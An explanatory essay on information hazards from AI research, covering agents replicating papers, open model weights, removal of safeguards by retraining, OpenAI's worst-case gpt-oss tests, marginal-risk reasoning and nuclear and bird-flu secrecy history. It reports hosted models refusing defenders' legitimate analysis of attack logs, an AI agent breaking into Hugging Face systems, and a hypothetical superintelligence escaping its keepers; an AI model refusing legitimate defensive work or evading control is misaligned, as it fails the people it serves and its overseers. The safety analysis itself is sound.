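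The best agent in the main experiment, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, which rose to 24.4% with different instructions and no option to stop early. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and three of them tried each paper. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour.

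Scores have risen quickly since then. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 2026 the newsletter Coding Beauty reported 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

Agents have done much worse on some newer tests. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference and gave agents the paper and whatever its authors had released. To succeed, an agent had to run the experiment itself and get close enough to the published number. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. For papers without code, the best success rate was 15%.

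PaperBenchX tests whether AI models can reproduce 93 papers, some of which involve physics simulations. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced only 13 of the 93, according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). 量子位 also notes that a simulation can produce the right number from the wrong physical model, so matching the published number is not enough to reproduce a paper.

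In a third test, FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley deleted the code for the main contribution from 48 computer science projects and asked agents to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 projects, with five hours for each and no internet access.

| Test | What agents start with | What the score measures | Best result |
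|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, 2025 | Paper and authors' clarifications | Weighted share of requirements met | 21.0% |
| PaperBench, 2026 | The same | The same | 93.0% |
| RECLAIM, full release | Paper, code, data and weights | Papers whose chosen result the agent reproduced | 41% |
| RECLAIM, no code | Paper and public data | The same | 15% |
| PaperBenchX | Tasks built from 93 papers | Papers fully reproduced | 14% |
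| FrontierCS 2 | Project code without its main contribution | Tasks on which the agent beat the authors | 58% |

These results are less contradictory than they look. PaperBench's scores include partial credit, while the RECLAIM figures in the table leave out partial successes, which RECLAIM grades separately. When authors had released code and data but no weights, RECLAIM's strongest agent reproduced 27% of the papers but got at least a partial result on 67%. Starace and colleagues also warned that future models might have seen the authors' code in training, since most of it was online. None of the four models in RECLAIM was among the strongest available, so its figures are weak evidence of what the best agents could do. PaperBenchX did test a leading model, and its low score suggests that complete, reliable reproduction is still difficult, at least when the work includes physical simulation.

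### Does a paper become more hazardous with time?

A paper's text stays the same after publication while its readers' tools improve. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes tests on four papers, one from 2016. Anyone who assessed that paper's hazards in 2016 by counting the people who could implement it would have reached a number that is now much too low.

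Agents may also get better at replication in particular. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describes Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters trained to replicate papers. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks that it had not trained on. (Faraday directs other coding agents, so its size understates the resources involved.)

An agent can also make many attempts cheaply. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would have an 80% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that lacks a crucial detail may fail in the same way every time. The agent also has to recognise a success, which it can do by comparing its results with the numbers in the paper. In RECLAIM, the most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against those numbers.

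Raff found that papers with more tables were easier to reproduce, and suspected that exact figures gave him a target. If the team with the half-price training method wants to hinder readers, it therefore has more reason to withhold its measurements. An agent could still try the idea, but it would not know what saving to expect, so it might give up on a correct version or settle for a poor one.

Authors who withhold their code as a precaution are partly relying on readers' lack of skill. RECLAIM suggests that withholding code still helps somewhat. The strongest agent overall reproduced 14 of the 34 papers with a full release but only 4 of the 33 without code. However, the two groups contained different papers, and those without code may have been harder to reproduce anyway. The protection will shrink as agents get better at writing the missing code.

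As AI agents improve, a paper may become more dangerous and then less so, because an agent good enough to fill every gap in the paper may eventually not need it. Suppose an amateur can do nothing with some attack paper today. In two years, an agent could help him carry out the attack in a day with the paper or in a week without it, so the paper would save him six days. A few years later, agents might need only an hour either way. The paper would then make almost no difference, although the attack would be easier than ever.

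FrontierCS 2 offers some evidence for this, since agents often improved on a contribution after someone had deleted its code. But they had the rest of the working project, and probably a way to measure their progress. A finding that took a lot of compute to establish, such as the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training text, is harder to replace. An agent can apply the rule in seconds but would need compute-intensive experiments to discover it. Papers that report such findings could keep growing more useful to people with agents for longer than other papers.

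### Cheap tests, expensive uses and staff who leave

The tests favour papers that are cheap to check. Starace and colleagues gave each agent one modest graphics processor, and the agents' submissions ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that still supported each paper's main claim and excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on an H100 chip. At the $2 an hour they assumed, that limit is $192 of compute, while training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

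More compute would not have fixed the failures in RECLAIM, though. In the 48 attempts with the largest budgets, agents used only 6.2% of the available compute and succeeded once. They mostly gave up early or made mistakes, which better agents may avoid.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing the company's own research work. The agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and did especially well at checking training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). This suggests that agents already supply some of the practical skill that papers omit, but still lack an important part of it.

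Even a perfect agent would not provide chips. It might reproduce a small test of the half-price method for a few hundred dollars, but only a handful of companies train models at frontier scale, and their engineers could probably implement the method anyway. The agent would save them some time. It matters much more when someone can misuse a finding on an ordinary computer, because lack of skill may have been the main obstacle.

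Know-how also moves when staff change employers. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge that Collins traced between laser laboratories involved someone moving for a long period. An engineer who leaves an AI company takes along much of what its papers omitted, and no publication policy can prevent that. The gaps in a paper may therefore hinder strangers more than close competitors, who can hire people with the know-how. Hiring a few people may not be enough for a very large project. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but the original project had needed several thousand staff.

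An engineer can work for only one or two employers at a time, but any number of people can run copies of the same agent. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can use whatever research skill the model has without persuading an expert to help or asking Alibaba for permission.

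## Model weights and code: files that carry an ability

Model weights are a capability artifact, an object that gives its holder an ability without the understanding needed to create it. The weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, are a very long list of numbers. Reading them doesn't teach anyone how to replicate a paper, but a suitable computer running them can do much of the work. A finished program for breaking into a server is also a capability artifact, because it works for someone who could never have found the flaw it exploits. Training code is closer to a recipe, since its holder still has to gather data and pay for the training.

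### Which hazard fits weights

Bostrom limits information hazards to true information. Model weights can fit this definition even though they are not statements, because a blueprint, one of his examples of a data hazard, is not a statement either. People call a blueprint correct if the thing it describes works. In the same sense, a file of weights is correct if it behaves like the developer's copy, and a corrupted file is like a faulty blueprint. A file can be correct in this sense even if the model does harm by producing falsehoods, such as fraudulent letters.

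"Data hazard" therefore fits the file fairly well, since weights are specific, easy to copy and very hard to work out from a general idea. But the label doesn't capture how little the holder has to do. Running a model from its weights takes a computer, not the engineers and plutonium needed to build a bomb from a blueprint. Weights are also harder to redact than a paper, where an author can cut a dangerous paragraph. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it.

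Another candidate is what Bostrom calls an information infrastructure misuse hazard, the risk that an information system will serve a harmful purpose while working as intended. His example is a government database that a later, worse government uses against its opponents. The category fits a hosted chatbot that helps a fraudster write letters. It fits a downloaded model less well once the fraudster has trained it to stop refusing, because the model then works as he intends but not as its developer intended. The category also describes a running system and does not address copying, which is what makes releasing weights so different from launching a chatbot.

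The third candidate, which sounds the most promising, is Bostrom's "artificial intelligence hazard", a computer-related risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any equipment it controls at the start. He imagines a superintelligence that can only exchange text with its human keepers but escapes by persuading them or by hacking. The danger is what the AI does on its own initiative, so a model that helps a fraudster on request does not qualify. Publishing weights could create this hazard only if the model were capable enough to be dangerous by itself.

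Bostrom separates artificial intelligence hazards from information system hazards, a category that covers viruses and corrupted software, although his summary table lists the first as a kind of the second. In a footnote, he notes that an advanced AI and a human brain are both, in a sense, information systems. He thinks the risks from intelligence in general are so varied that a category containing all of them would not be very illuminating. He makes an exception for special cases, such as a virus that infects an AI's operating system. He adds that AI risks can also count as development hazards.

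Published weights are a data hazard in how they spread and often a misuse hazard in their effect. Neither label helps much with decisions about release, which depend on what recipients need to use the file and what control the developer keeps.

### One capability in five forms

Suppose a laboratory has trained a large model that is good at finding security flaws in software. It could publish the weights, the training code, the training data or a paper about the model. Or it could keep all four private and let customers send requests to the model on the laboratory's computers.

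| Form | Skill the recipient needs | Hardware the recipient needs | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | High: write the code, gather data and fill the gaps | A training cluster | Omitted details, until readers work them out | No: readers keep copies and remember the idea |
| Training code | Fairly high: gather data and fix failed runs | A training cluster | None that a programmer cannot delete | No: copies remain |
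| Training data | Fairly high: choose and run a training method | A training cluster, or less to improve an existing model | Only the removal of hazardous items beforehand | No: copies remain |
| Weights | Low to moderate: install and run the model | From one good computer to a large server | Refusals, until someone trains them away; gaps in knowledge last longer | No: websites can stop new downloads, but copies remain |
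| Hosted access | Very low: type a request | A phone or laptop | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans | Mostly: the developer can withdraw the model but not the answers people saved |

Someone who receives a paper, code or data still has to pay for the training. Weights are the result of that training, so they would also help people who could never afford to train a model, while the paper would mainly help other laboratories, as with GPT-2. If the laboratory had used the half-price training method, the weights would probably not reveal the method.

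To use a downloaded model, a person needs hardware that can run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats the computing infrastructure needed to run a model as a separate part of access. But hardware is a weaker barrier than these requirements suggest, because people can rent it or use a company that hosts open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that such hosts know which models they are running and could help monitor them.

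Model weights are unusual because they are both permanent once released and nearly ready to use. A published paper is just as permanent but less ready to use. Hosted access is the easiest form to use, but the developer keeps the most control over it, so ease of use is a poor guide to hazard.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update to GPT-4o in April, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. It could only have published a better version and hoped that people would switch.

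### What survives a download

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model further until it complies. Further training can weaken the refusals even when its purpose is innocent. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

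Removable safeguards still have some value. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them. But one skilled person can share a modified copy, which others then only have to find. Content filters that come with the weights are even weaker, because a user can leave them off.

A more durable approach is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025), removing harmful material from the training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as adding defences afterwards. The filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on ordinary tasks. Casper and colleagues report that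 the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

Filtering training data works better against some hazards than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can keep a model from learning a whole field of science or engineering. It seems to do little about general tendencies, such as producing abusive language, or about narrow scientific topics. Nobody yet knows whether it can separate attackers' skills from defenders' where the two overlap, as in computer security. A filtered model can also use any document its user supplies, so filtering protects best against people who could not find or recognise the missing material themselves.

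For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of training text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full amount. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model may still learn a fact that appears in its training data 50 times instead of 100.

### How a hosted model leaks

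Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of its capability through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. A rival can do something similar with answers bought from a hosted service, without seeing the weights.

A rival that trains a new model on a hosted model's answers gets only part of the ability, since the new model learns from those answers and still needs a reasonably strong base. The original developer can limit each customer's requests and look for suspicious patterns. But honest customers also send many requests, and banning an account does not erase the answers it has collected. Hosted access is therefore much less reversible for a well-funded competitor than for an ordinary user.

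Theft would be worse, because the thief would get the entire model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Leading closed models are particularly attractive targets because they are usually better than any model available for download.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

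In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Developers had often judged such releases by how reliably the model refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what the model can do after someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as the attacker and retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity.

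OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could substantially improve an existing model but could not build a comparable one from scratch. The assumption makes sense because a group that could build a comparable model would gain little from OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

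Retraining cut refusals to almost zero without damaging the model's general ability. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat the company's closed model o3 on one test, by one point, and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability level. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an open DeepSeek model with web access. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, and the model still scored below o3. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

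OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. Wallace and colleagues called the added risk small.

Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, which strengthens their comparison with other open models. The others would probably have improved with the same training, which would make the contribution of gpt-oss even smaller. The finding that the model could not reach High is less secure, because it depends on the training methods and data that OpenAI had in 2025, and the weights will still be available to people with better methods. Most of the tests also used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

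Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI set its own standard, which it can change, and applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. AISI considers careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model the two most important precautions for open releases. Full access lets auditors modify the model as an attacker would.

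The study was itself an information hazard because it described how to make a model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues kept the retrained weights private and published the method only in outline. They judged that being open about the process was worth the remaining risk.

### Judging a release by what is already available

OpenAI's second question was how much the release added to existing dangers, known as its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues argued for this approach in early 2024. They reasoned in part that a model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

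Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and give evidence of the added risk. The analysis should also cover its assumptions and how easily new defences could reduce that risk. They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the danger.

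The approach can also show that a risk is serious. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models lacked the guardrails of closed ones and had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, with some of the software running on a phone.

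The rating for software flaws is now badly out of date. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models. AISI warned that open models might take longer to match the more recent jump in ability shown by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

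An open model can add risk even if it only matches an older closed one, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban users. It adds less risk if those controls work poorly, such as when people can easily trick the closed model into helping them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their decisions on marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive checks for open models that outperform the best closed models, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below them.

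The main objection is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5% over what is already available, and 5% is considered acceptable. After 20 releases, the risk is about 2.7 times the starting level, although every release passed the test. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own approach.

How much risk a new model seems to add depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. In its example, the twentieth release adds 5% to the risk from existing models, but total risk is by then about 165% above the pre-AI baseline. The paper also found that developers often do not make clear which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)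 likewise found that developers' baselines vary, and that some compare their models with human performance.

The 2026 framework's tiered checks have a similar weakness, because the closed frontier keeps advancing. A model well below that frontier today would get only light checks, even though it may be stronger than any model that existed a year or two ago.

Some companies go further, as OpenAI did in 2025, and reserve the right to relax their safeguards to match a rival's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general but warns that this version of it could increase total risk.

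The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators first set a level of total risk they will tolerate, then judge each addition against it. This accounts for how risks add up, but once other developers' models have pushed the total past the limit, one company holding back may achieve very little. The limit therefore works only if it binds most developers.

Society can also reduce the risk by improving its defences. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that model safeguards are not the only protection, since social media platforms moderate content and suppliers control the ingredients of weapons. It also argues that rules focused on model safeguards discourage open models most. Outside defences strengthen the case for release where they work, but they do not exist for every threat.

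### Who does withholding delay?

"What is already available" varies by person and organization. A spy agency may be able to steal a model's weights, but a small hospital trying to protect its computers cannot. Commey therefore asks whether withholding a model might delay defenders more than attackers.

His mathematical model has three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and many scattered defenders. A laboratory can control access, give selected defenders a head start before public release, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them immediately with minimal restrictions.

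Commey makes four main assumptions. The laboratory sticks to its announced policy. Each group's chance of obtaining a substitute stays constant over time and does not depend on the other groups. A substitute is either good enough or useless. Finally, one number can combine all the benefits and harms:

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r.

Here W(r) is the welfare that results from policy r, b_r(t) is the benefit at time t, including privacy, competition and local control, and H_r(t) is the expected harm at that time. Harm grows when attackers gain an advantage over defenders or when opportunists misuse the model. The factor e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later years, and I_r is a one-off loss that arises mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

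When a model is withheld, a group obtains substitutes at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey proves that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when the attackers' λ is higher. If the model is equally useful to everyone, immediate release adds e^(−λt) to a group's chance of having the capability at time t.

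In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years to find a substitute. After one year of withholding, the attackers have a 61% chance of having found one and the defenders a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. But opportunists with no other source would gain 100 points. The fact that sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders is therefore not enough to justify release, as Commey stresses.

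A head start for defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute. For a defender who deploys at rate μ during a head start of τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. A scheme such as Project Glasswing therefore needs fast repairs more than a long period of exclusive access.

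| Policy | Assumed benefit per year | Welfare in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Head start of 1.72 years, then release with safeguards | 0.17, then 0.34 | −1.067 |
| Immediate release with safeguards | 0.34 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.08 | −1.459 |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 0.40 | −1.955 |

The units are invented, so only the order and relative gaps matter. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came first in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. When he let the assumptions vary more widely, the share for controlled access rose to 32%. He warns that these shares are not probabilities.

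Commey says his most consequential structural assumption is the ordering of the benefits. The baseline gives release with safeguards more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access. If both had a benefit of 0.08, then with the baseline ρ of 0.35, the welfare of immediate release with safeguards would fall by 0.26/0.35, or about 0.74, to about −1.86, well below controlled access. The head start would also fall below controlled access if it lost its extra benefits. The baseline result in favour of release therefore depends on how much openness is worth for reasons other than delay, and Commey did not estimate that value from data.

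Publicly released weights can help defenders respond to an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. Commey points out that emergency access for identified responders, or a vetted private copy of a model, could meet the same need without public release.

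## How AI hazards differ from nuclear and biological ones

Physicists and biologists had to decide what to do with dangerous findings long before AI researchers did. Physicists first tried to keep their findings secret voluntarily, and Congress later imposed secrecy by law. Biologists have relied mostly on expert advice and on conditions attached to research grants.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

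In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled the Nazis, realised that if one particle could make a nucleus give off two, each of those might set off another reaction, and so on. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy had no place in science.

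In January 1939, Szilard, then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission. If fission released new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible after all. When he raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a chain reaction that would probably never happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and preparing for it.

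By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date they arrived but delay printing, so that authors would keep credit for being first. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Several prominent physicists agreed, and the Columbia group held back its own papers. The plan collapsed in April because a French group refused to join.

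A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit and a committee of scientists began reviewing American fission papers before publication, after the government declined to take part.

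In AI research too, withholding a measurement can cause more delay than withholding an idea. Carbon was an obvious candidate for a moderator, but the Germans lacked a reliable measurement of its neutron absorption. The same may be true of the half-price training method. But the American silence mattered so much only because the Germans made a mistake, which nobody could have counted on.

### Why the French refused

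On 2 February 1939, Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot, who led the group in Paris, that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

When a cable finally came, the French thought it was the private venture of two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. They doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact not to publish. If someone else published first, they might lose the credit and the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany, and thought a bomb was many years away. An American news release had also misled them into thinking the main result was already out. Joliot answered, "Question studied my opinion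 is to publish now."

On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The number mattered because a chain reaction continues only if at least one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another. With two neutrons per fission, roughly the Columbia estimate, a reactor can lose half of them and still sustain the reaction. With 3.5, it can lose about 71%. The true figure is about 2.5, which allows a loss of 60%. The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

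Joliot's refusal shows that an agreement not to publish depends on each member's confidence that the others will keep it. His group had little reason to withhold its results if it expected a rival to publish within weeks. Leading AI companies are in a similar position when they are only months apart, except that they could lose customers as well as credit.

### Secret from the moment of creation

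After the war, Congress replaced voluntary silence with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created Restricted Data, a category that covers nearly all information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such information is "born classified", meaning that the law restricts it as soon as it exists, before any official decides that it is dangerous.

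This applies even to people with no connection to the government. A physicist could in principle work something out alone and have no right to keep his notes, because he lacks a security clearance. Rules from 1998 soften this by requiring the energy secretary or the deputy to decide personally, and in writing, before the government classifies privately produced information. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

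An early draft of the Act would have restricted the technology but not the basic science behind it. Legislators found the two too hard to separate, so they restricted both. In 1954, Congress loosened the rules because industry needed the information to build power stations.

Treating information as secret from the moment it is created saves officials from judging every finding, but it is tolerable only if the subject is narrow. Few people outside the nuclear industry need to know how to produce weapons material. A similar rule for "all data concerning the training of neural networks" would cover spam filters, hospital software and many university courses.

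### A bomb article from public sources

In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources. The government replied that some of the material had never been public, and that combining public facts could itself endanger the country. *The Progressive* fought the government in court, although *Scientific American* had given in to a similar government demand in 1950 and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

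In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since building one takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and finish sooner. Recognising which public facts mattered had also taken skill.

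Warren relied heavily on the argument that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, the damage to press freedom could later be corrected, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. But this argument can justify almost any ban. If nuclear war is a million times worse than wrongly silencing a magazine, a chance of just over one in a million that the article will cause a war is enough to block it. People who fear human extinction from AI can argue for secrecy in the same way, so they too need evidence that the probability is more than a guess.

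The ban failed within months. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A letter from a member of the public also disclosed the secret. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

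The case suggests that a collection of public facts can be hazardous even if each fact is harmless, but that a ban won't work for long once outsiders can assemble the collection themselves. AI makes such a ban harder to maintain, because an agent that can read thousands of documents overnight can do much of the searching that Morland did by hand.

### The bird flu papers

During the case, a group of American scientists warned that genetic engineering might one day lead to similar disputes. One arose in 2011, after Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

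The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only give advice, to review the two papers. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted the journals to publish the main conclusion (the idea, in Bostrom's terms) and leave out details that would let someone recreate the virus (the data).

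In March 2012, the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers and new information. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority now thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that knowing them could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that existing monitoring systems could detect such a virus before it spread.

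Ken Berns, a member of the board, also gave a practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international way to pass the withheld details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Both sides on the board called for a system of controlled access. Redaction is much more useful when such a system already exists, like the one IBBIS now provides for the protein-screening data.

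The board had also entered the dispute only after the experiments were over and the papers were ready to print. Later American policies moved the main decision to when researchers apply for funding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies* (Epstein, 2025) describes rules under which officials review risky proposals before funding them. A 2013 framework, for example, allowed certain flu experiments only if the resulting virus could also arise through natural evolution. All these policies, including the one issued in 2024, cover only government-funded research.

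### Producers, misusers and missing pieces

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the bird flu dispute and two other cases to argue against treating disclosure as a simple choice between openness and secrecy.

In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed even vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, critics feared that someone could use the same method to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Defenders of publication replied that other scientists might otherwise make the same mistake with a human virus. The paper also prompted work on drugs that do not depend on the vaccine.

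In the second case, secrecy prolonged a false alarm. In 2013, researchers described what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment, but this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the existing antitoxins did work.

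Lewis and colleagues distinguish the people who produce hazardous information from those who might misuse it. If the likely misusers are a few sophisticated states, publishing something easy to discover adds little risk, because they probably know it already. If they are many unskilled people, they may be unable to make even an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it can be dangerous. This distinction also applies well to AI. A simple way to trick a chatbot would teach an intelligence agency nothing new but could be very useful to thousands of petty criminals.

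Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The most hazardous piece is the one hardest to find, which may be a broadly useful technique or a practical skill rather than an experimental result. A reviewer therefore has to ask what an attacker would still lack. This is why Lewis and colleagues think nobody can write a clear-cut list of dangerous biological findings. US policy in 2012 singled out 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, or 105 combinations, but hazardous work can fall outside all of them.

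### Restricting the data that biological AI learns from

Some biologists now want to restrict data because of what an AI model could learn from it. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference in 2025. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of biological data. The lowest contains the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data from which a model could learn how viruses with pandemic potential become more dangerous than their known natural forms.

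At the strictest levels, approved scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. The proposal applies to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

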